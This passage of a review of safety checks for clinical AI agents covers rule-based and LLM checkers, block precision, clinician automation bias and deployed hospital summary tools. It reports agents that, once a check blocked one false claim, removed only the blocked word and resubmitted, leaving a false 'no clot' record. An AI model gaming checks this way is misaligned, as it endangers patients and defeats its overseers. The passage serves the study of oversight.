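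3. The agent removed the false status and recorded the change to biopsy. The software saved this version, and the agent's final report said correctly that the work-up was unfinished.

The second attempt cited real sources and its quotation was exact, so the rules did not block it. Without the LLM checker, a patient with a growing nodule could have dropped out of follow-up.

Other agents also changed only what the check had rejected, with worse results. In one run, the hospital's own CT report was still a draft, and an automated alert had flagged a possible clot in the lung. The agent cited an outside scan from two days earlier, recorded the clot as definitely absent, and described the report as final. A rule blocked the word "final" because nobody had released the report. The agent deleted that word and resubmitted the rest, so the record then said that the patient had no clot.

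A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs in which the checks had correctly blocked something. When a rule finds one false claim, the software should therefore treat the entry's other statements as doubtful. It could require a fresh source for each before accepting the revision.

### What a block costs

Block precision measures how often a check is right when it stops something:

*block precision = blocked actions that would have been errors ÷ all blocked actions*

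With the rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks were justified, a precision of 36%. With the LLM checker added, 191 of 595 blocks were justified, a precision of 32%. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from the rule that rejects any status claim without a defined check. If that rule caught no real errors, removing it would raise the rules' precision to about 53%.

Of the 595 blocks in 546 runs, 404 were unnecessary. A reduction of 6.2 percentage points over the same number of runs means about 34 fewer runs with a serious error, so the hospital would have about 12 unnecessary blocks for each run it kept free of serious error.

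That is acceptable if the agent deals with the blocks itself. In this study, blocked actions went back to the agents, and the share of tasks they completed correctly didn't detectably fall. The main drawback was slower runs. The slowest agent, Qwen3.8-27B, went from 348 to 481 seconds per run, not counting the checker's own time. If every block went to a clinician instead, the unnecessary blocks alone would cause an average of three interruptions for every four tasks. The software should return a blocked draft to the agent first and involve a person only if the revisions fail.

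As with flagged citations, false alarms make up a larger share of blocks when errors are rare. If *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong actions that the check catches and *f* the share of correct actions that it blocks, then:

*block precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))*

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* reports this effect for its strongest LLM checker. Its warnings would be right 63% of the time if 5% of runs contained an error, but only 25% of the time if 1% did. This may partly explain why only 4 of the rules' 35 blocks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 were justified. A hospital that moves to a better agent should expect a larger share of false alarms and measure block precision again.

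#### A larger checker

Eminovic and colleagues tested a more capable checker on the two agents that ran on the hospital's server, replacing Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The new checker blocked 135 actions instead of 240, but its precision was 28%, slightly lower than before. The rate of serious errors was 2.1 percentage points higher, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher.

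The researchers infer that the remaining errors look well supported to any checker. This fits the MRI case, where the letter contained what the agent recorded. But the evidence is thin, because the test covered two agents once each and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a prompt that the researchers had refined with the smaller model. A larger checker may still help modestly.

### Rules written as code

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer list of rules on MedAgentBench. The benchmark has no written policy, so they used language models to draft one with 88 requirements. Of these, 57 were real requirements that an agent could meet, and the researchers judged that code could enforce 34.

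The team programmed 23 of the 34 rules. One of the others was already in the benchmark, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the correct dose units for each drug. These ten are therefore among the rules a hospital would want most.

| GPT-5 on MedAgentBench | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 39% | 64% |
| A separate tool for each kind of request | 23% | 59% |
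| Separate tools with the 23 rules | 0% | 67% |

The 0% violation rate was guaranteed because the software rejected every call that broke one of the rules. The agent could still have made clinical errors, and a third of the tasks failed. The completion rate, which is more informative, rose by eight points when the researchers added rules to the separate tools, perhaps because each rejection came with an explanation that the agent could use to try again. The three-point advantage over general web requests could be due to chance.

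One technique that Hong and colleagues used in a parallel test with an airline would suit hospitals well. The tool for cancelling a ticket needed only the ticket number, so they made the agent supply the customer's number too, which let software check who owned the ticket. A tool for ordering potassium could likewise require the ID of the laboratory result behind the order. The software could then look up the result, check which patient it belongs to and how old it is, and recalculate the dose.

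#### The same policy in Cedar

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the same 88 requirements into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. A program checked the translated rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and another language model checked that they matched the original wording. The team also copied some restrictions from the tools that Hong and colleagues built.

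One of the Cedar rules blocks a write if the agent has already tried the same write in this session and it failed. If a potassium order times out, this rule prevents a blind retry, which could cause a double dose. But the original policy allowed a retry once the agent had confirmed that the first attempt left nothing behind, and the Cedar version has no such exception. An agent that read back the record and found no order still couldn't send it again, and the patient would go untreated.

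Two other rules would cause similar problems. One stops the agent from making any more tool calls after a tool error, so as written it would also block the read-back. The other rejects every test order that isn't marked "stat" (immediate). This rule came from the benchmark's tools, where every order is expected to be urgent, but in a hospital it would block a routine repeat potassium test.

Mondl and colleagues replayed runs that had already passed the 23 hand-written rules, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 that attempted a write. They present the high block rates as evidence of broader coverage, but they didn't count how many of the blocked writes were correct, so the block precision is unknown. A replay also can't show whether an agent would have revised its action successfully after a block.

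Code has the advantage that people can find such mistakes by reading it. A pharmacist could understand the rule about failed writes and ask for the missing exception. Before switching a rule on, a hospital can also test it on old runs that clinicians have confirmed as correct and examine every write it blocks.

### Fixed rules compared with LLM checkers

Ghafouri provides the clearest comparison by type of error. The study tested the same rule-based checker and six LLM checkers on the 60 wrong-patient runs and on 356 runs with other inserted errors. The checkers saw each run after it had ended, so the results show which errors they can recognise but not which they would have prevented.

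| Inserted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by most of the six LLM checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never taken | 100% | 90% |
| Order, or lack of one, contradicts the laboratory value | 100% | 85% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
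| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors, including wrong patient | 71% | 87% |

Together, the two methods caught 97% of the errors. The rules did badly on codes because the checker had no test for them, and a table matching each task to its correct codes would fix that. The main advantage of an LLM checker is that it can catch errors nobody thought to write a rule for.

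LLM checkers were less consistent at acting on the errors they detected. In nine of 40 reviewed cases that they had passed as safe, their explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the other five checkers all caught. Using all six checkers worked only slightly better than using the best one alone, because they tended to miss the same errors.

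The LLM checkers also flagged between 1% and 14% of correct runs, depending on the model. The study can't give a comparable figure for the rules because Ghafouri used those same rules to select the correct runs.

A second comparison concerns reading the record, not writing to it. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested checks that decide whether a task really requires a patient's name or other identifiers. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had proposed 1,356 unnecessary lookups and 3,832 necessary ones:

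| Who decides | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Necessary lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule couldn't fail here, because it used the same labels that defined the right answer. For the same reason, a rule is preferable when the software knows the type of task, as it does when a clinician starts the agent from a menu. A language model is needed only when the request arrives as free text.

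Lee and colleagues found that a different model made fewer mistakes as a checker than the agent's own model did. The Charité results don't clearly confirm this. With Gemma-4-31B as the agent, switching the checker from Gemma-4-31B to a different model lowered serious errors by 2.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A hospital should use fixed rules to check everything it can state exactly, such as the patient's identity, the age of a test result, the dose calculation and whether a source exists. Rules are fast and produce the same result for the same input, and staff can correct them. The LLM checker should then review the writes that pass, especially for notes that change "possible" to "definite".

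### Errors that pass both checks

With both checks in place, 17.4% of the Charité runs with a misleading document still ended in a serious error. A false statement satisfies the rules if it comes from a real, current document about the right patient. The LLM checker then lets it through because the document supports it.

Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, and requiring the agent to state its uncertainty when sources disagree. This should help in the collapsed lung case, where the department's own report named the correct side, but it can't help when the misleading document is the only source. For those cases, a rule can require a stronger kind of evidence, so that only a radiology report can establish that an MRI was normal.

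Omissions are the other weak point, because there is no text for a checker to flag. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, created pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. They gave each note to LLM checkers with the consultation transcript. Across eight designs, the checkers rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would score 50%. Changing the wording or taking a vote among several answers did not make the checkers reliable.

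Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method found 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt that followed the same steps found 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Most omissions would therefore still reach any clinician who signs the note.

Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues give the example of a finding that is missing from the examination section but referred to in the doctor's conclusion. An agent's note could similarly omit the repeat potassium test from its plan but mention it in the summary. When a task has a known list of required orders, the software can avoid this problem by checking the orders instead of the note.

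## Studies of clinicians as the final check

Many of the errors that get past automated checks will reach the clinician who signs the note or approves the order. Studies of doctors reviewing AI drafts suggest that clinicians will miss a large share of these errors.

A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) is the closest match to an agent's everyday work. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the replies. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so about 53 of 80 (four per doctor) would have gone out uncorrected. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one doctor fixed all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. All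 of the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured it in a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

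Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. This gap is an average over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it didn't affect the doctors' work on the three cases without errors, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points.

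*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did much worse. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
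|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other doctors have resisted wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the tool was wrong, although medical students deferred to it more. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and cardiologists usually spotted them. The cardiologists reported the fabrications themselves, so the 6.5% may leave out any they overlooked.

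The results may be mixed because some errors are easier to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. This can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, but it fits reviewers' trouble with omissions. If a draft omits a drug allergy, a doctor can find the error only by opening the record, and nothing in the draft prompts them to.

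In the skin study, even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view. A request to approve an order usually works this way, because the doctor sees the proposed order first.

#### Explanations and warnings

Showing doctors why the AI reached its answer doesn't seem to protect them from its biases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were just as susceptible to its biased answers.

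A warning about the specific case did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases. ChatGPT-5.1 gave flawed advice on three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either could explain the higher score. Half the advice was wrong, so a red signal was probably right more often than it would be in a hospital, where errors are rarer.

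#### From advice to orders

These studies tested advice and drafts. None had a clinician approve an order that an agent was about to place, let alone an order from a task that had been only partly saved. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks.

Some of the studies also made errors unusually common. Biro and colleagues planted them in 4 of 18 drafts, and in the two ChatGPT trials, the doctors who got flawed advice got it in half their cases. Doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic hospitals, argues that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will look less closely at the next one. But doctors on a ward know their patients and are responsible for the outcome,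 which may make them more careful than volunteers in a simulation. The two-thirds miss rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a hospital's own reviewers will do, but it is a reason to test them.

### What frequent medication alerts do

Hospitals have a much longer record with another interruption before a write, the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually justified, while the share of drug interaction overrides that were justified ranged from 0% to 95%.

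*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians there overrode 95% of all alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to look for the cause of alert fatigue. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw, and acceptance of new reminders did not fall over time. The study compared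 clinicians with one another, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

If requests from an agent followed the same pattern, three extra requests per visit would cut the response to each to about a third of its original level (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A hurried doctor dismisses an alert by overriding it and an agent's request by approving it, and the write goes through in both cases.

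Sorting alerts by severity may help. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals, only one of which had software that ranked alerts by severity. Clinicians there accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The rate may have been 100% only because the software didn't allow overrides. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, the evidence that tiered alerts are feasible comes from single-site studies.

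### Reviews and wasted reviews at 200 writes a day

Suppose agents on several wards make 200 writes a day: 40 orders, 100 notes and 60 appointments. Assume that 5% of each kind are wrong, which makes 10 wrong writes, and that automated checks catch six of them. Assume also a block precision of one third, close to the figure from the Charité study. Then:

*reviews of blocked writes = wrong writes caught ÷ block precision = 6 ÷ ⅓ = 18*

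*wasted reviews = 18 − 6 = 12*

The hospital could have a person review only these 18 writes, or require more reviews. The table assumes two minutes per review and false alarms spread evenly over the three kinds of write.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Wasted reviews | Wrong writes that a person sees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every write | 200 | 190 | 10 | 6 h 40 min |
| Approve all orders, and other writes only if blocked | 54 | 47 | 7 | 1 h 48 min |
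| Approve only blocked writes | 18 | 12 | 6 | 36 min |
| Review a random tenth after saving | 20 | 19 | 1 | 40 min |

Reviewers who approve every write see all ten errors, but they would stop only three or four if they missed two thirds of them, as the doctors did in the study by Biro and colleagues. Reviewers who see only the 18 blocked writes would do as well if they recognised four of the six errors among them. That seems achievable when the request shows which check failed, though nobody appears to have measured it.

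Two minutes is also optimistic for a note. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that editing each draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation. At that rate, 100 notes would take seven and a half hours. A Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). Staff could approve all 200 writes in 17 minutes by spending five seconds on each, but they would hardly have read them.

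A better agent would reduce this work only modestly. If only 1% of writes were wrong and the checks performed as before, the reviewer would get about 14 requests a day instead of 18, and more than 90% of them would be false alarms.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed limit on each reviewer's load. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A doctor with an hour a day to review requests could handle 30 at two minutes each. That would cover the blocked writes, but not all the orders as well.

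### Orders, notes and appointments

Orders need approval before the agent sends them, because a nurse may give the drug before anyone reviews the order. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends explicit approval of every order and every change to the medication list. This is practical as long as orders are a small part of the agent's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that approval of every action is already proving hard to sustain, according to the AI industry's own evidence. It cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, though they also interrupt agents more often.

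Notes can wait as drafts until a clinician signs them, since a delay of an hour rarely harms anyone. Saving them without review is risky because other staff and agents will copy from them. One participant in the interviews for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that AI-written histories would lead to "terrible mistakes" if they entered permanent records unreviewed in large enough numbers. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a doctor who reviews such a note has usually heard the conversation, whereas an agent's summary of an old chart may contain nothing the doctor remembers, so the summary needs links to its sources.

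Appointments are the best candidates for review after the fact. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts this kind of review only if the actions are easy to reverse, there are too many to approve one by one, and anomalies can be detected reliably. A routine booking on the wrong day is usually easy to reverse, as long as somebody notices before that day. Cancellations and urgent bookings should need approval, because a mistake such as cancelling a follow-up scan for a growing lung nodule is not easy to reverse.

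Reviewing prescriptions after the fact has had modest results. In a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists later reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so about one review in 40 changed a prescription. A single pair of anticoagulant types caused half of the alerts, so correcting one rule might have spared the pharmacists much of the work.

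#### The case for approval by risk level

Applying different checks to different writes amounts to approval by risk level, which has the widest support. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) allows mere supervision only for low-risk systems, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. The Singapore Consensus reports that several sources now favour oversight that varies with the length and stakes of the task.

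Software can choose what a person reviews based on the potential harm of a write or the agent's chance of being wrong. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the second approach. A small model diagnosed 551 patients with acute illnesses. It then rated whether it had collected enough evidence for a diagnosis, without seeing its own reasoning or answer. When the software accepted the half with the highest ratings, 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct. The other half, which a doctor would review, contained 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses, or about three errors in every ten cases.

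This success didn't carry over to every group of patients. For patients with acute abdominal pain, the software needed five runs per case to meet the target of 95% correct with enough certainty. For a mixture of specialties, and for liver cancer records without the imaging, a doctor had to review every case because no share of them was safe to accept. A hospital would have to repeat the test in each department before letting any writes through this way.

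Emanuel and colleagues argue in JAMA that the human check may become the weaker part of the system. According to Epocrates (2026), they think AI alone will probably soon do better than doctors, or teams that doctors control, at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. A reviewer can turn a right decision into a wrong one, but also supplies facts that are missing from the record and that a better model can't infer, for example that the patient has just vomited the last potassium dose.

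### What a request for review must show

A message that asks "Approve potassium 40 mEq?" invites a reflex. In the request below, the agent has already ordered the repeat test, and a freshness rule has blocked the potassium order:

| Part of the request | Potassium example |
|---|---|
| Patient and sources | Name, date of birth, and potassium 3.1 mmol/L from 06:00, with a link to the result. Searches at 13:00 found no newer result and no potassium given since |
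| Failed check | The result is seven hours old, and the limit is four |
| Proposed change | Potassium 40 mEq by mouth, now |
| Already saved | Repeat potassium test at 17:00 |
| If nobody answers by 13:15 | The order stays unsent, and the software calls the senior doctor on duty |

The sources come first so that the doctor can form a view before seeing the agent's proposal. The skin study supports this order. The sources should include the original data. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also concludes that doctors may need the source data to verify AI summaries.

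It is less clear whether the software should show the agent's reasoning. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends it for high-stakes approvals, but the trials above suggest that explanations don't protect doctors from wrong advice. The software could show the data and the failed check immediately, and the reasoning only when the doctor asks for it. A doctor can verify in seconds that a result is seven hours old, but would need longer to check a paragraph about why potassium matters.

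The doctor also needs more choices than yes and no. The Singapore Consensus describes Amazon's tools for building agents, which distinguish between confirming an action and taking back control to change it. Here the best response may be to move the 17:00 repeat test up to now and decide about the potassium afterwards. The line about what is already saved matters because a doctor who doesn't know about that test may order another.

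Doctors quickly dismiss alerts that appear while they are doing something else in a chart, according to interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One participant would have welcomed a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Routine requests could similarly be grouped by patient and held until the ward round, while a request about an urgent potassium order goes out at once. The software should also save each answer, so that it doesn't ask again about a rejected order unless the patient's record has changed. Clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues learned to ignore repeated alerts.

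No published study seems to have tested what happens when nobody answers an agent's request for approval. Treating silence as approval would remove the check when the ward is busiest, and letting the request expire could leave the patient untreated. The safer default depends on what the agent is trying to write. An order should stay unsent while the software contacts the next person, a note can remain a visible draft, and a routine appointment can be booked and listed for later review.

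A hospital can plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. The software would occasionally insert a faulty order into the queue, record the reviewer's decision and discard the order even if the reviewer approved it. Collecting enough decisions for a useful estimate takes time. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

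## What deployed hospital systems and incident reports show

In late 2026, most hospital AI reads the record or drafts text for a clinician. Few hospitals seem to let an agent change a patient's clinical record without approval, so the best measurements from live systems are of summaries, not orders.

### What runs in hospitals in late 2026

*Epic Unveils ‘Agent Factory’ and Custom Foundation Models at HIMSS 2026* (HIT Consultant, 2026) reports that more than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI, but this figure covers any AI feature, so it doesn't show how many hospitals run agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. In the same survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department,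 so a hospital's own list of its agents may be incomplete. Imprivata, the company behind the survey, sells digital security and has a commercial interest in the subject.

The vendors' descriptions give a better idea of what these tools may do:

| Tool | What it does | Writes without approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's connection to Epic | Reads the chart | None |
| Epic's AI Charting | Drafts notes and queues orders from a conversation with the patient | None described |
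| MEDITECH's claim denial agents | Find out why an insurer refused a claim and draft an appeal | None described |
| Early agents built with Epic's Agent Factory | Administrative tasks | Unclear |
| Epic's Penny | Billing codes and appeals | Planned |

The first row comes from Heymann (2026), the second from Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, and the third from a later round-up by HIT Consultant. Heymann dates the connection to 1 September 2026. Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes the first of these agents. Isenhour (2026) reports that Epic was still developing the platform with a select group of partners in August.

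Epic plans to give its agents more freedom in billing first. In *Real Results Right Now*, Epic promises that its billing agent, Penny, will complete coding sessions and submit appeals independently, within limits that each organisation sets. Penny will start with emergency and radiology visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. Billing is a sensible place to start, because a wrong code usually costs money before it hurts anyone. It could still affect a patient's care if another program later reads the code as part of the medical history.

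Nobody seems to have published how many writes hospital agents make without approval, or how many of those are wrong.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

The most detailed account of a live system is *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). It describes ChatEHR, a chat window inside Stanford's EHR where clinicians can ask about a patient's record.

The user chooses the types of data and a time range. The software then collects that part of the record, mostly through FHIR, and gives it to the model along with the question. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it, sends the pieces in parallel and combines the answers. The software can handle records of up to 20 million tokens.

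In this design, the model doesn't run its own searches, so the chat is closer to a single-pass model than to an agent. This avoids some of the failures that agents have in benchmarks, such as misspelling a search parameter or repeating a useless search. A user can still pick too short a time range, and the model is instructed to mention this possibility when it can't find an answer.

Stanford also runs seven automations on the same platform, each applying a fixed prompt to many records. One looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and another looks for infections after surgery. The automations flag patients or extract data, and staff decide what to do next. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they gave feedback on.

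Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers on 9 September 2025, provided they watched a training video. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users ran 23,000 sessions, and about 100 people used the chat on a typical day. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries.

#### How Stanford counts the errors

To estimate how often the summaries are wrong, Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact, the automatic fact-checker for health records:

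1. Software cuts the summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece of the summary, it finds up to 200 pieces of the record with the most similar meaning.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether those pieces support every clinically relevant fact.
4. The model sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it. It also rates the worst harm the summary could cause, from none to death.

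They did this once for the pilot and again after the launch, using a random tenth of the sessions:

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

After the launch, summaries had a mean of 2.33 unsupported claims, but half had at most one, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. A doctor who has just read several summaries with no unsupported claims may be unprepared for one with four. If the sample was representative, ChatEHR wrote about 7,200 summaries in those three months, with about 17,000 unsupported claims in total, including trivial ones.

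Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or wrongly inferred care plans. In the potassium task, an agent that confused the order of events could report the pre-treatment potassium of 3.1 as the post-treatment result.

The estimate could be too high because a true statement counts as a hallucination if its evidence isn't among the 200 retrieved pieces. It could also be too low, since a false statement can pass if an outdated note supports it. VeriFact agreed closely with clinicians, but Stanford's adapted version may not, and it doesn't look for omissions.

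User ratings would have been a much worse guide. Only about 5% of users gave any, and two thirds of the ratings were positive.

#### Watching for changes

Each of Stanford's automations has a test set of real patients with answers that clinicians have confirmed. The team reruns the test whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. It also periodically refetches the data for some of the test patients and compares them with the originals. If the data have changed, the problem is in the connection to the record or in how staff document care, not in the model.

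A hospital could apply the second check to agents with very little extra work. If a software update made the potassium search return an empty list, every agent that relied on it would conclude that no patient had a potassium result. Running the search each night on ten patients with known results would reveal the fault by morning.

Shah and colleagues also expect clinicians to verify less as they get used to the tool. They recommend tracking how often users open the source documents, and they plan to link each extracted fact to its place in the record. Scout, a chart-search tool that Gao and colleagues developed at Duke, already gives a citation for every claim.

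Stanford's error figures have no human baseline, and doctors who search a long chart by hand also miss things. In one case, a pathologist had used almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the tumour. In the patient's record, ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital, which led to a definite answer.

### Epic's summaries in seven hospitals

In August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a summary tool for hospital patients, using 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters across a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives their main results.

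The researchers built an agent to detect hallucinations by splitting each summary into single facts and checking them one at a time. They developed it on 30 summaries and validated it against physicians' judgements on five others. They then ran it on the remaining 671, which contained 40,452 facts. It flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 facts.

Yesil Science calls these facts fabricated, but the figure includes any false alarms by the detector. In the validation, the detector and the physicians agreed on 286 of 295 facts (96.95%). This is less impressive than it looks because, if about 12% of the facts were hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians on about 88% of them.

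The nine disagreements also limit how precise the 11.79% can be. If the same share held for the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to represent seven hospitals, so the real uncertainty is wider than this range.

The error counts for Epic's tool (seven per summary) and Stanford's (2.33) aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different detectors on different patients and divided the text differently. A longer summary also has more facts to get wrong.

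#### Why the tool read so few notes

On average, the summaries drew on 5.8% of the available notes. A length limit may explain this. The plan for a trial of Epic's chart summaries, reproduced by Syfrah, gives a maximum of 24,000 characters or 30 notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that an earlier version at UC San Diego could handle 8,192 tokens, including its answer. If IP Insights also stopped at 30 notes, it would read 5.8% of the notes for a patient with about 520.

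A low share can be acceptable. Epic describes its inpatient summaries as highlights of recent data, and a good summary of the past two days can leave out most of a ten-year history. But a doctor may take a missing fact as evidence that the chart doesn't contain it. If the summary doesn't mention kidney disease, the doctor can't tell whether the patient has healthy kidneys or the tool didn't retrieve the kidney specialist's notes. The software that sends notes to the model could print their number and dates at the top of each summary.

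#### Two summaries of the same patient

The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each made up of an original and the tool's second version. The text was identical in 32.7% of pairs, and the meaning was identical in 37.9%. If all pairs with identical text were counted as identical in meaning, only about 8% of the pairs with different wording had the same meaning.

A summary contains about 60 facts, and one added or dropped fact could be enough to prevent a match, so many of the differences may be small. New notes could also explain some of them. Even so, two doctors who each generate a summary for the same patient may well read different facts, and an agent that uses the summary as a source would be affected by the same differences.

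In the accompanying survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Since roughly one fact in eight was flagged, this willingness to check so little seems more worrying than the distrust Yesil Science infers from the same 45.9% figure.

### Drafts that doctors sign

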